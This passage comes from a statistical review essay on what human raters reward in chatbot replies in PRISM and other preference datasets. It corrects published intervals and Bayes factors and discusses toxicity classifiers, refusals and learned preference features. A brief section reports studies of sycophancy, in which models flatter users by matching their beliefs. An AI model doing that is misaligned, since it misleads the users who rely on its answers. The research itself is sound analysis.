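The intervals published as 95% intervals are also too narrow. The coefficient of 1.036 has a standard error of 0.090 and a published interval from 0.888 to 1.185. That interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, as a 90% interval does. A 95% interval should extend 1.96, from 0.86 to 1.21. The likely cause is a default setting in brms, the statistics package the researchers used. The package's output, as reproduced in *13.6 Testing hypotheses*, includes a note that intervals for one-sided tests are 90% intervals, and these tests were one-sided.

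The paper's "Bayes factors" are less impressive than they look. The one for reasoning and nuance is given as 4,000. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, but for a one-sided test, brms divides the probability that the coefficient has the tested sign by the probability that it has the opposite sign, according to R Documentation's *hypothesis.brmsfit*. It estimates these probabilities from random draws of plausible coefficients, of which there were 4,000 here. If all the draws have the same sign, the ratio is infinite, as an answer to Ivan explains in *Evidence ratios when using default priors*, and the researchers reported the number of draws instead. With twice as many draws, they would have reported 8,000 on the same evidence. The ratio also compares only positive and negative effects, leaving out the possibility of no effect.

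Their threshold of 100 therefore means about 1% of the draws had the wrong sign, much like a one-sided p-value of 0.01. They tested curiosity for a positive effect in one regression and a negative effect in the other, which suggests they chose at least some directions after seeing the estimates. If so, an estimate would pass the threshold by chance about 2% of the time. Seven predictors, two outcomes and four sets of conversations (all of them together, then each of the three types) make 56 tests, so about one false positive would be unsurprising.

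This matters for a few findings that only just pass, including two about controversial conversations. It doesn't undermine the results for reasoning and nuance or for personal stories, because those are many standard errors from zero.

### Why reasoning and nuance share one coefficient

In PRISM the reasoning and nuance scores had a correlation of about 0.9. A regression can separate two predictors only through the cases in which they differ, and here there were few. With two predictors correlated at r, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of

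$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

which is about 5.3 when r is 0.9. The standard errors would be more than twice as large as with unrelated predictors. Kyrychenko and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the two scores together and using the product.

Unlike an average, the product of the reasoning and nuance scores is low when either score is low. A reply that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36, as does one that scores 0.9 for reasoning and 0.4 for nuance. A one-sided argument that scores 0.9 for reasoning and 0.1 for nuance gets only 0.09. The coefficient therefore describes replies that have both qualities, and a rater's love of well-argued, one-sided answers barely affects it. The product also grows faster at the upper end of the scale. Raising both scores from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05, while raising both from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.15.

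Before merging the scores, the researchers tried to estimate how well the independent part of each one predicted the top pick, and the two coefficients were roughly equal. This is some evidence that nuance matters independently. But the scores have a correlation of 0.9, so only about a fifth of the variation in either is independent of the other, and much of that is probably classifier error.

### How curiosity can win and still score lower

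Breaking the results down by conversation type partly resolves the puzzle. Each cell below shows the coefficient for the top pick, followed by the coefficient for the log of the score.

| Quality | Unguided | Values-guided | Controversy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 0.766 / 1.018 | 1.304 / 1.261 | 1.453 / 1.571 |
| Curiosity | 0.508 / −0.103 (ns) | −0.011 (ns) / −0.324 | 0.129 (ns) / −0.287 |
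| Compassion | 0.018 (ns) / 0.274 | −0.128 (ns) / 0.299 | 0.014 (ns) / 0.116 (ns) |
| Affinity | 0.080 (ns) / 0.090 (ns) | 0.195 (ns) / 0.055 (ns) | 0.364 (ns) / 0.326 |
| Respect | 0.011 (ns) / 0.037 (ns) | 0.010 (ns) / −0.084 (ns) | −0.364 (ns) / −0.363 |
| Personal story | −0.485 / −0.804 | −0.451 / −0.758 | −0.705 / −0.826 |

Curious replies won more often only in unguided conversations, where their scores were not clearly lower. In the other two types of conversation, they scored clearly lower and had no clear advantage in winning. The overall figures conflict partly because they combine these different situations. Someone who opens with "Hello" or a vague request for recipes may welcome a question, while someone who has just asked whether abortion is wrong may see a question as a way of avoiding the answer.

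The result for unguided conversations still needs explaining, because a reply that wins more often would normally have higher scores. The logarithm is one possible reason. On a log scale, the distance from 1 to 50 is more than five times the distance from 50 to 100, so a few very low scores can outweigh many good ones. Suppose a plain reply gets 60 from everyone, while a curious reply gets 80 from eight people out of ten and 5 from the other two. The curious reply wins 80% of the time and has a higher ordinary average, 65 against 60. But its average on the log scale corresponds to a score of about 46, so it would come out worse in the second regression.

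This would explain the pattern if people disagree more about curious replies than about other replies. The paper doesn't report how much the scores for curious replies vary, but PRISM is public, so anyone could check. Repeating the regression with untransformed scores would be an even simpler test.

Another reason could be that curious replies are common where every reply scores badly. If a user's message is unclear, a question may be the best of four poor replies and be chosen with a score of only 40. The regression adjusts for differences between conversations, but the adjustment is imprecise because each conversation has only a few replies.

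Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude from such differences that training on choices alone may lose important details. Their results imply that the form of the data affects what a chatbot learns. A reward model trained on PRISM's top picks would slightly reward questions, while one trained on the logarithm of the scores would slightly penalise them, even though both draw on the same people's judgements of the same replies.

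In the overall column, the score coefficient for personal stories is −0.650, which is closer to zero than the coefficient for any of the three conversation types. Affinity's overall coefficient is negative, although its estimates for all three types are positive. A simple average of the types could not produce either result. As the paper describes it, the overall regression has no predictor for conversation type, so differences between the types may have affected these coefficients. For personal stories, the separate estimates are probably the better guide.

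### Compassion depends on the conversation

Compassion's pattern is the reverse of curiosity's, and the log scale could be part of the reason too. A kind reply may rarely be the favourite but also rarely get a 1, which would raise its average on a log scale without helping it win more comparisons.

The first regression may also be poorly suited to compassion. In each conversation, one reply wins, so what matters is how a reply compares with its rivals. A regression built for such contests extends the Bradley–Terry formula to several replies:

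$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j)}$$

The sum runs over all the replies to the same message, so a quality they all share equally cancels out. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe an ordinary logistic regression, which treats each reply as a separate case. Suppose all four replies to a grieving user score 0.8 for compassion, and all four replies to a request for a recipe score 0.1. One reply wins in each conversation, so the win rate is 25% at both levels of compassion. The regression would estimate that compassion has no effect in these eight replies, although neither user could choose a more or less compassionate reply. Conversations like these pull the coefficient toward zero.

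How much this matters depends on whether compassion varies mostly between conversations or within them, and the researchers' analysis of user messages suggests that much of it varies between them. They fitted a further set of regressions that predict each quality of the reply from the qualities of the user's message. Compassion had by far the strongest link to itself, with a coefficient of 1.084. The corresponding figures were 0.626 for affinity, 0.543 for reasoning and nuance, 0.397 for respect and 0.242 for personal stories. (The paper leaves unclear whether these regressions also use logarithms, so the figures are better for comparison than for calculation.)

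Curiosity is the exception. More curious messages got replies with slightly less curiosity (−0.078) and more reasoning and nuance (0.120). This is desirable because a person who asks a question usually wants an answer rather than another question.

Respectful messages got less compassionate replies (−0.458). The regression holds the message's other qualities constant, so this coefficient is about messages that are respectful without being more compassionate, such as "Could you kindly explain how a mortgage works?", which mentions nobody in need of compassion. Well-reasoned and nuanced messages got replies with less compassion (−0.362) and fewer personal stories (−0.426), perhaps because they were more often about policy than about people.

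Replies to messages with personal stories were only slightly more compassionate (0.045). This may be because most stories people tell a chatbot are not sad, unlike that of the student whose dog died.

Kyrychenko and colleagues find the mirroring encouraging because it suggests that users can set the tone of a conversation. The data are consistent with that reading, but the topic of the message could also explain the mirroring. If a user expresses concern for a sick friend, any sensible reply will also be about illness and friendship, whatever the user's tone. To separate tone from topic, a researcher would have to send the models the same request in several tones and compare the replies.

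### Length, refusals and closing questions

Kirk and colleagues had already looked for text features associated with higher scores. They compared replies from Cohere's Command, the model that won most often in PRISM, with replies from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, formed hypotheses about what people liked, and tested them with a regression on 30,049 replies to opening messages. This regression predicts the raw score from 1 to 100, so its coefficients are in points.

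| Feature of the reply | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| Last character is a question mark | +2.6 |
| Contains a numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Contains a line break | −10.8 |
| Contains a phrase like "As an AI language model" | −2.3 |
| Contains a refusal phrase | −9.0 |
| Names the model or its maker | −3.6 |

The features overlap, so the rows can be misleading if read one at a time. A list nearly always contains line breaks, so a reply with a list scores a net of about 3.6 points lower than a single paragraph of the same length. The paper's examples of refusals and of "as an AI" phrases both include "I don't hold personal opinions", so the regression may not separate these two features well.

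The penalty for refusals also looks smaller when measured by how often replies won. About 9% of conversations included at least one refusal, and in those, a reply that didn't refuse won 73% of the time. But if one reply in four is a refusal, a rater choosing at random would pick one of the others 75% of the time. That percentage is lower when several replies refused or fewer than four appeared, so people may have avoided refusals slightly.

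Together, the seven features explain 5.6% of the variance in scores. A low figure was to be expected, because people disagree so much. When different participants rated the same reply to the same message, their scores differed by 35 points on average, and no list of text features could predict differences between ratings of the same text. Still, the low figure means that a developer who got length, lists and closing questions exactly right would know little about the score a given person would give.

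The two studies seem to conflict on closing questions. Kirk and colleagues found that ending with a question goes with higher scores, and Kyrychenko and colleagues found that curiosity goes with lower ones. But the studies measured different things. "Would you like to know more?" is a closing question, but it is more of an offer than an attempt to understand the user, and a curious question in the middle of a reply doesn't count as a closing one. One study also used plain scores and the other used their logarithms. In the example above, with scores of 80 and 5, the curious reply beats the plain one on plain scores but loses on logarithms.

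The studies also differ in how they treat the language models. The PRISM team's regression doesn't control for which model wrote the reply. If Command often ended its replies with a question, some of its popularity would show up as a benefit of closing questions. This is a real possibility, because the team formed its hypotheses partly by reading Command's replies and then tested them on data that included those replies. Because of these differences, the findings don't contradict each other, and neither settles whether a given question helps.

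Length raises a doubt in the other direction. Kyrychenko and colleagues have no predictor for it, and a longer reply has more room for reasons and points of view. Length probably accounts for some of the large coefficient for reasoning and nuance but not for most of it. At 2.7 points per 100 characters, a reply would need nearly 300 more characters to gain 8 points, the estimated gain from 0.1 more reasoning and nuance. That would roughly double a reply of 50 words. (The comparison is rough, since one regression uses logarithms.)

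### Respect and personal stories

The oddest result in the table of conversation types is that more respectful replies had lower scores in controversial conversations (coefficient −0.363). Refusals may help to explain this, because models in 2023 often declined to answer controversial questions, using plenty of respectful language. One participant asked whether a trans woman should be allowed to compete professionally against other women. Two versions of Claude gave identical replies, saying that they had no definitive view and that "there are reasonable arguments on multiple sides", without giving any of the arguments. The participant scored the replies 5 and 6.

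The ranking of models is consistent with this. Kirk and colleagues found that Claude 2 did worse in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, while Zephyr, a small open model, did better. Kyrychenko and colleagues' regression has no predictor for refusals. If refusals are respectful but contain little reasoning, this omission would lower the coefficient for respect and raise the one for reasoning and nuance. The coefficient for reasoning and nuance is indeed highest in controversial conversations.

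Not everyone minds a polite refusal, however. Two other participants asked which religion is best and got nearly the same answer, that religion is personal and no single one is best. They rated it 67 and 90. The respect result also only just passes the threshold, as does the positive coefficient for affinity in the same conversations (0.326). Affinity might have helped because people like a reply that seems to share their outlook on a divisive subject, but with so many tests either result could be due to chance.

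The result for personal stories is much firmer. It is negative in both regressions and in all three types of conversation, though its size varies with the rater's age. The paper gives no examples of replies that scored high for personal story, so it's hard to know what the classifier detected. The obvious explanation is that people dislike it when a chatbot invents a past. But the classifier may also react to sentences such as "I was created by Anthropic to be helpful", which are first-person statements about the speaker's background. If it does, the coefficient would partly reflect the 3.6-point penalty that the PRISM team found for replies that name the model or its maker. Reading a hundred of the highest-scoring replies would probably show which kind of sentence the classifier detected.

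### What 50-word replies from 2023 can show

All of these results are correlations. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not test whether adding compassion to a reply changed its score, and neither study measured whether replies were correct. A model can give specific reasons when it has the right information, but may offer sympathy or a question when it doesn't. The analysis adjusts for each model's average level of knowledge, but not for how that knowledge varies between topics. Part of the coefficient for reasoning and nuance may therefore reflect raters' preference for correct replies.

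The word limit affects some qualities more than others. A ten-word follow-up question takes up a fifth of a 50-word reply, leaving less room for the answer, but only about 3% of a 300-word reply. A personal story takes up even more space because it needs a few sentences to make sense.

Raters also scored a chatbot's question before they could see whether it led to a better reply. If a chatbot asks the student how much revision is left, its next reply can be more specific, but PRISM's participants scored the question alongside replies that had already given advice. In the later turns, both replies came from the same model and built on the same history, so raters could not compare the winner's better-informed reply with one from a rival that hadn't asked.

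The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans white, Western and educated. Many conversations were on subjects the researchers had asked for, so participants may have been less eager for practical help or comfort than people who open a chatbot because they need it. The models have also changed since 2023. Current chatbots rarely answer with one word or a question mark, so a rater today would more often compare four competent replies with adequate reasoning. Differences in manner might then affect scores more than they did in 2023, or the remaining differences in reasoning might still determine the scores, and we can't tell which from the PRISM ratings.

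## How these qualities relate to toxicity

Kyrychenko and colleagues included toxicity as the seventh predictor in their regressions on PRISM. With the other qualities held fixed, replies with higher toxicity scores were more often the top pick but had lower overall scores. Curiosity showed the same reversal, but it is harder to accept for toxicity, because few people would expect a rude reply to be picked more often.

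| Conversations | Coefficient for being the top pick (standard error) | Coefficient for the log of the score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.729 (0.285) | −0.659 (0.123) |
| Unguided | 0.225, ns (0.592) | −0.123, ns (0.251) |
| Values-guided | 0.726, ns (0.675) | −0.243, ns (0.263) |
| Controversy-guided | 0.914 (0.392) | −0.655 (0.189) |

The published percentages contain the same arithmetic mistake as those for the other qualities. After correction, a rise of 0.1 in toxicity increases a reply's odds of being the top pick by 7.6% (published as 10.73%) and lowers its score by 6.4% (published as 4.83%). A 25% chance of being the top pick would rise to about 26%, and a score of 60 would fall to about 56.

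The evidence for lower scores is much stronger than the evidence for extra top picks. The score coefficient is more than five standard errors from zero, while the top-pick coefficient is 2.6 standard errors from zero. Of the 4,000 random draws behind the top-pick estimate, 28 had the wrong sign, and the result would have missed the paper's threshold if 40 had. The top-pick result could be the one false positive that might be expected among the paper's 56 tests.

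Both effects are statistically clear only in controversial conversations, but this doesn't show that people judge toxicity differently in those conversations. The top-pick estimate for values-guided conversations is almost the same as the overall estimate, but much less precise. Although controversial conversations were the least common type, they had the smallest standard errors for toxicity, probably because toxicity scores varied most in them.

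### Winning more often with a lower average

If the reversal is real, the simplest explanation is that people disagree about blunt replies. Suppose raters compare a blunt reply with a milder one in each of ten conversations. The blunt reply wins six times by 80 to 75 and loses four times by 10 to 70. It wins more often than it loses, but its average score is 52, against 73 for the milder replies. On the log scale used in the regression, the averages correspond to scores of about 35 and 73. The logarithm widens a gap that already exists in the ordinary averages. In the earlier example, the logarithm created the gap, because the curious reply had the higher ordinary average.

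PRISM shows some sign of such a division. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted an "anti-woke" model that would argue with them, and others who wanted neutrality. Research on social media also suggests that toxicity attracts some people and repels others. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts reduced the time people spent on their feeds, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew more replies than others. They use this evidence to criticise Jigsaw's definition, which assumes that toxic comments make people leave.

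If raters are divided in this way, their scores should vary more for blunt replies than for other replies. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### How few replies are toxic

Kirk and colleagues ran every text in PRISM through OpenAI's moderation service, which flags hateful, harassing, sexual or violent content. Their paper gives the flagged share as 0.06%, but its appendix lists 634 flagged texts out of 106,554, or 0.6%, so the lower figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The service flagged 162 of the 68,371 model replies (0.24%), mostly for harassment, and 1.7% of users' messages. The researchers warn that the service may miss some harmful texts.

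Toxic replies would be rare even if they had been severely undercounted. For comparison, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) analysed 1.25 million news comments, of which crowd raters called 7.6% toxic. Perspective gives every reply a toxicity score, including mild ones, so the PRISM coefficients must come largely from differences between replies that hardly anyone would call toxic, such as one scoring 0.03 and another scoring 0.15. These coefficients are weak evidence about how people would rate an insult like "It was a dog. Grow up."

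Rarity also makes the classifier's false alarms more important. Yue's main subject is how a labeller's errors distort comparisons between groups of comments, and the same reasoning applies to a comparison of top picks with losing replies. Let D be the share of toxic replies among top picks minus the share among losing replies. If a classifier flags a fraction t of the truly toxic replies and a fraction f of the harmless ones, and both fractions are the same in the two groups, then

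$$D_{\text{classifier}} = (t-f)\,D_{\text{people}}$$

Such errors shrink the difference between the groups, but they can't create one, and they can reverse it only if the classifier is worse than guessing. Errors that are more common in one group than the other can create or reverse a difference. Suppose people would call 0.2% of replies in each group toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of these. It also wrongly flags 2% of the top picks and 1% of the losing replies. It would then flag 2.2% of top picks and 1.2% of losing replies in total, so toxicity would seem to help a reply win even though people see no difference between the groups. The regressions use graded scores rather than flags, but uneven errors can bias their results in the same way.

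### Sensitive words

The classifier would make uneven errors if it gave higher toxicity scores to replies that merely name a sensitive subject. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests, it scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Later studies found that Perspective flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often. Hateful language is also hard to tell from a reply that argues against it, since both use many of the same words.

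In PRISM's controversial conversations, a specific answer would contain more of these words than a vague one. If people prefer specific answers, a higher toxicity score would then appear to make them like a reply more. Including reasoning and nuance in the regression should remove part of this effect, but those scores are noisy too. These words may also have raised toxicity scores less by the time Kyrychenko and colleagues used Perspective, because Jigsaw had already run a public competition to reduce this bias and retrained the model. How much of the bias remained is uncertain.

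Sensitive words could also explain the lower scores, even if no reply is rude. In another invented example, one user asks whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All four replies score 0.02 for toxicity, and the user gives each about 75. A second user asks whether schools should teach a novel that contains a racial slur. One reply discusses the slur, scores 0.30 for toxicity and gets 45 from the user. The other three are vague, score 0.05 and get 35. The reply that discusses the slur wins its conversation, but its user score is about 30 points lower than those of the pizza replies. Higher toxicity scores then go with winning within a conversation, but with lower user scores across conversations.

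The regressions include a term for each conversation, which should account for some subjects drawing lower scores than others. But according to the paper's supplement, this term was the only estimate that did not pass the researchers' checks in the score regressions for values-guided and controversial conversations. The researchers got similar results when they refitted both regressions without it, so the term probably accounted for little, and differences between subjects may still be part of the −0.655 for controversial conversations.

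### Refusals

Users may also prefer blunt replies because the alternatives refuse to answer. A user who asks whether billionaires should exist might choose "No, that much money is a theft from everyone else" over a courteous statement that the model has no opinions. The first reply would probably have the higher toxicity score, but the user may prefer it simply because it answers the question.

This probably explains less than the sensitive words do. Refusals were uncommon in PRISM, and the replies competing with them won about as often as chance would predict. The regression also adjusts for each model's average popularity, so it compares a model's blunter replies only with its own milder ones.

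The evidence against refusals as an explanation is limited, however, because Kirk and colleagues detected them by searching for stock phrases. An evasive reply, such as one that says there are good arguments on all sides but gives none, may contain no such phrase. Such replies were probably most common in controversial conversations, where toxicity's apparent benefit is also clearest.

### Tests on the public data

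Kyrychenko and colleagues have posted the data and code for their analyses, so researchers should be able to test these explanations even after the Perspective API closes.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| People disagree about blunt replies | Replies with high toxicity scores get more widely spread overall scores than other replies on the same subject |
| The classifier reacts to sensitive words | Most of the replies with the highest toxicity scores name a sensitive subject without being rude to anyone |
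| Blunt replies beat refusals and evasions | The top-pick coefficient falls toward zero in conversations where all the replies answer the question |
| Some subjects draw lower scores | The score coefficient moves toward zero when the regression compares each reply only with its rivals |

The best first step would be for two people to read the few hundred replies with the highest toxicity scores and mark whether each insults someone, quotes an insult or only mentions a sensitive subject. They could do this in an afternoon or two. If hardly any of the replies are insulting, the coefficients provide little evidence about how people rate rudeness.

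The last test in the table needs only a small change to the regression. A researcher would subtract each conversation's average toxicity from the toxicity of each reply in it, and do the same with the other qualities and the overall score. That removes everything the replies in a conversation share, including the subject and the user's mood. I suspect the score coefficient would shrink noticeably, while the top-pick coefficient would change less, because only one reply in each conversation can be the top pick, however sensitive the subject is.

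### Users who write toxic messages

Kyrychenko and colleagues also tested whether the toxicity of a user's opening message changes how the user scores toxic replies. They found a positive interaction (0.244) and concluded that people who write toxic messages rate toxic replies higher. They warned that personalising a chatbot to such a person could create a feedback loop of negative content.

"Higher" here means higher than other users rate them. An interaction is added to the main effect, which was −0.659. If the main effect is about the same in the regression that includes the interaction, the coefficient for a reply's toxicity is

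$$-0.659 + 0.244 \times (\text{toxicity of the user's message})$$

The coefficient for reply toxicity is −0.659 when the user's message has no toxicity and −0.415 when the message scores the maximum of 1. With 0.1 more toxicity in the reply, a score of 60 would fall to about 56 in the first case and to between 57 and 58 in the second. People who write toxic messages seem to mind toxic replies less, but they still give them lower scores. A chatbot trained on their slider scores would learn to avoid toxicity somewhat less strongly than one trained on other people's. The feedback loop is a more realistic worry for training on top picks, where toxicity already had a positive coefficient.

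The interaction is also uncertain. It passed the paper's threshold as narrowly as the top-pick result did, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.45. Sensitive words could also produce it, because someone who asks about a slur has little reason to object when the reply repeats it.

More toxic messages drew model replies that scored higher for toxicity (0.197) and, more surprisingly, compassion (0.288). Respect (0.131), affinity (0.115) and the combined score for reasoning and nuance (0.103) also rose, while curiosity didn't change measurably. No other quality of the message had nearly as much influence on the reply's toxicity. The message's respectfulness, for instance, made almost no difference (−0.007, not significant).

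A reply can easily score higher on both toxicity and compassion. Suppose a user writes, "My brother called me a fat idiot at dinner. What do I say to him?" The classifier may give this message a high toxicity score, even though the user is the one who was insulted. A reply that begins "I'm sorry your brother called you a fat idiot" repeats the insult and expresses sympathy, so both scores would rise. Other messages may be abusive toward the model, which could answer with a soothing apology. Kyrychenko and colleagues present the link between toxicity and compassion as remarkable. It may be a good sign, but nobody can tell how good without knowing how many of these users were attacking someone and how many were describing an attack on themselves.

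### Toxicity as people perceive it

All of the toxicity coefficients so far come from a program's estimates, but OpenAssistant has labels from people. Its volunteers rated messages for rudeness, violence, quality and helpfulness, and gave yes-or-no labels for hate speech, sexual content and other inappropriate content. A researcher could therefore check directly whether people give ruder replies lower marks for quality.

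The published analyses do not directly test whether people dislike toxic replies. Kilcher and colleagues compared the volunteers' toxicity labels for 115,153 messages with scores from the open classifier Detoxify, which tests whether the software agrees with people. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduces another dataset with ratings of single qualities, reports that creativity and humour in OpenAssistant each correlate with quality at below 0.35. No corresponding figure for rudeness appears to be public.

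Anyone can calculate one, but it would need care. Low marks for rude replies, like the project's rankings, may only reflect its guidelines. The project also removed messages that several volunteers had flagged as spam or trolling, which may have included the rudest replies. More than half of the 161,443 messages are from the user's side of the conversation, where rudeness means something different, so the calculation should include only the assistant's replies. Even then, the result would mostly describe how people judge rudeness in text written by another person playing a chatbot.

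A study needs separate ratings of toxicity and respect to compare the two. In 2023, Muralikumar, Yang and McDonald had people rate toxicity, respectfulness, formality and stereotypes, and compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. The same design would suit PRISM's replies, which already have overall scores from the people who received them.

The language models likely to replace Perspective have their own bias. Yue found that they wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among news comments that most crowd raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" or similar word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias,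 and it didn't show in their overall agreement with people.

The bias would especially damage research on compassion. A kind reply to the student whose dog died addresses the student in nearly every sentence, so a judge with this bias would make compassion look toxic. But when Yue tested Haiku on 78,874 turns of conversation between people and chatbots, it did not over-flag "you". That is reassuring, though the test covered only one model and one dataset, whose labels mark turns as unsafe rather than toxic.

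A sample of human labels can guard against such errors, but a plain random sample would be wasteful because OpenAI's service flagged only about two in every 1,000 PRISM replies. Yue's method, Threadsafe, uses the software's scores to find the texts whose labels matter most to the result and are hardest to predict, and people label more of those. Each text's chance of selection is known, so a labeled reply that had a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 replies. This weighting gives the right answer on average, however biased the software is, for comparisons such as the share of toxic replies among top picks against the share among the rest.

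### Whether respect is the opposite of toxicity

By Jigsaw's definitions, a reply can be neither respectful nor toxic. For example, "Write to the course office today" isn't rude, but it doesn't express appreciation or acknowledge the student either. Removing toxicity from a chatbot's replies would therefore not make them respectful. OpenAssistant instead uses a single scale from rude to polite. This treats rudeness and politeness as opposites, so its labels can't show whether they are.

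Kyrychenko and colleagues' results do not fit well with the idea that respect and toxicity are opposites. In controversial conversations, higher scores for respect and for toxicity both went with lower ratings (coefficients of −0.363 and −0.655). If the two were opposites, their coefficients should have different signs. More toxic messages also drew replies that scored higher on both respect and toxicity. The researchers also checked which predictors overlapped too much to separate, and they named toxicity, reasoning and nuance, but not respect.

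The missing overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two qualities can't be strongly correlated when one of them is very rare. Suppose a share p of replies are toxic, a share q are respectful, and no reply is both. Their correlation is then

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{p\,q}{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

If half of all replies are respectful, 0.24% are toxic and none are both, the correlation between respect and toxicity is only −0.05. If 7.6% were toxic, as in Yue's news data, it would be −0.29. If few OpenAssistant replies are rude, the correlation between rudeness and quality would be limited in the same way.

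The signs of the coefficients also have other possible explanations. Respect may have lowered scores because refusals are polite, and toxicity may have lowered them because sensitive subjects get low scores whatever the reply. Both could happen even if readers considered respect and rudeness exact opposites.

On balance, respect is better treated as separate from toxicity. An openly insulting reply is unlikely to seem respectful to the person it insults. But nearly all chatbot replies are far less toxic than that, and among them a low toxicity score is almost no guide to respect, so a study of how raters value respect has to measure it directly.

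## What other preference datasets reward in tone and manner

The coefficients from PRISM describe one set of short conversations, scored by one family of classifiers. Researchers have also studied PRISM with other tools and used the same tools on other preference data. They find that people in most datasets dislike evasive answers, as PRISM's participants did. But voters on some websites reward jokes and slang that PRISM's participants marked down.

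Much of this work draws on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write whatever they like to two language models and vote for the better reply. Voters learn the models' names only afterwards, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Another source is MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. Stanford Human Preferences pairs comments that people wrote on Reddit, rather than chatbot replies, and uses upvotes to measure which one readers preferred.

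### From a fixed list of qualities to learned ones

Researchers linked named qualities to raters' choices before PRISM existed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each pair of replies in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data by 23 features, then uses a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (72%). With the other features held constant, raters tended to choose the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

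Later work has narrowed that finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that chosen replies are only somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, and that the largest gaps often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example replies that models learn to imitate earlier in training. Of the three models it examines, only OLMo 3 had preference data that scored higher for sycophancy than its example replies. Some of a chatbot's flattery may therefore come from imitating examples rather than from raters' preferences.

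In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the qualities in seven datasets instead of starting from a fixed list, which would miss any preference that nobody thought to include. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

Their method starts by converting each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers subtract reply B's embedding from reply A's to represent how the two differ. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then summarises the difference as 32 features, of which only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. They train the network to rebuild the difference from those few features as accurately as possible, so each feature comes to represent a common way that replies in that dataset differ. The network gets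 no information about which reply won.

If an embedding had only two numbers, the compassionate reply (A) to the student whose dog died might be (0.8, 0.1) and the dry one (B) might be (0.2, 0.5). The difference, A minus B, would be (0.6, −0.4). A learned feature that multiplies the first number of the difference by 1 and the second by −0.5, then adds the results, would give this pair a value of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A positive value means that A has more of the quality, and a negative value means that B does.

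To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs with very high values for it and describes what sets the replies apart, perhaps as "offers emotional support instead of concrete advice". Another model gets only this description and marks which reply fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these marks correlate with its values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels.

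The raters' choices come in at the last step. To estimate a feature's effect on winning, the researchers fit this model:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\alpha+\beta d+\gamma \ell))}$$

Here d is 1 if A has more of the quality and 0 if B has more, and ℓ is A's word count minus B's. Suppose the more supportive of two equally long replies wins 40% of the time. Then A wins 40% of the time when it is the more supportive reply and 60% when B is. The model gives these figures when α = 0.405 and β = −0.811. If raters also like length, with γ = 0.01 per word, the compassionate reply to the student has a 39% chance of winning rather than 40%, because it is four words shorter than the dry one.

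The reported effect is the change from 60% to 40%, or −20 points. A reply with this effect wins 40% of its comparisons, so it is 10 points below an even split, not 20.

Each estimate controls for length but not for the other qualities. In this example, the supportive reply may lose because it lacks advice, which is also part of the feature's name. Kyrychenko and colleagues held their other measured qualities constant, so the two sets of results measure somewhat different things. Like Jigsaw's classifiers, the method also ignores the user's message. The researchers left it out because including it didn't improve predictions.

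Still, the features capture a good part of what decides a vote. They reached an average AUC of 0.672 in predicting choices, against 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with explanations that raters wrote for Community Alignment. In 60.4% of pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the four features active in that pair. Explanations also matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features in 33.3% of pairs, so many of the matches probably reflect vague descriptions.

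Other evidence also suggests that a short list of reasons can cover most preferences. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) asked 50 people to judge why Arena voters had preferred a reply, and they chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. The paper concludes that its 21 categories cover over 90% of preferences, though the participants were guessing at someone else's reasons.

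### Warmth with and without advice

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, returned to a fixed list, this time of 40 traits. For each trait, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two replies and marked which had more of it, or that neither stood out. The researchers then checked how often people had chosen the marked reply. If a is that share, the agreement beyond chance is

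$$\kappa = 2a-1$$

In PRISM, Gemini labelled one reply as more empathetic in 36% of pairs, and the more empathetic reply won 63.5% of those. This gives a κ of 0.27, which equals the gap between the two replies' win rates (63.5% − 36.5%) and so can be compared with the effects that Movva and colleagues report. Findeis and colleagues multiply κ by the share of pairs in which the trait differed to get a "strength", which is 0.10 for empathy. A trait that almost never differs between replies gets a low strength, even if raters feel strongly about it.

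The more empathetic reply won 72.5% of such pairs in MultiPref but only 53.5% in Chatbot Arena. The more polite reply won 70.5% of the time in MultiPref, 63% in PRISM and 50.5% in Chatbot Arena.

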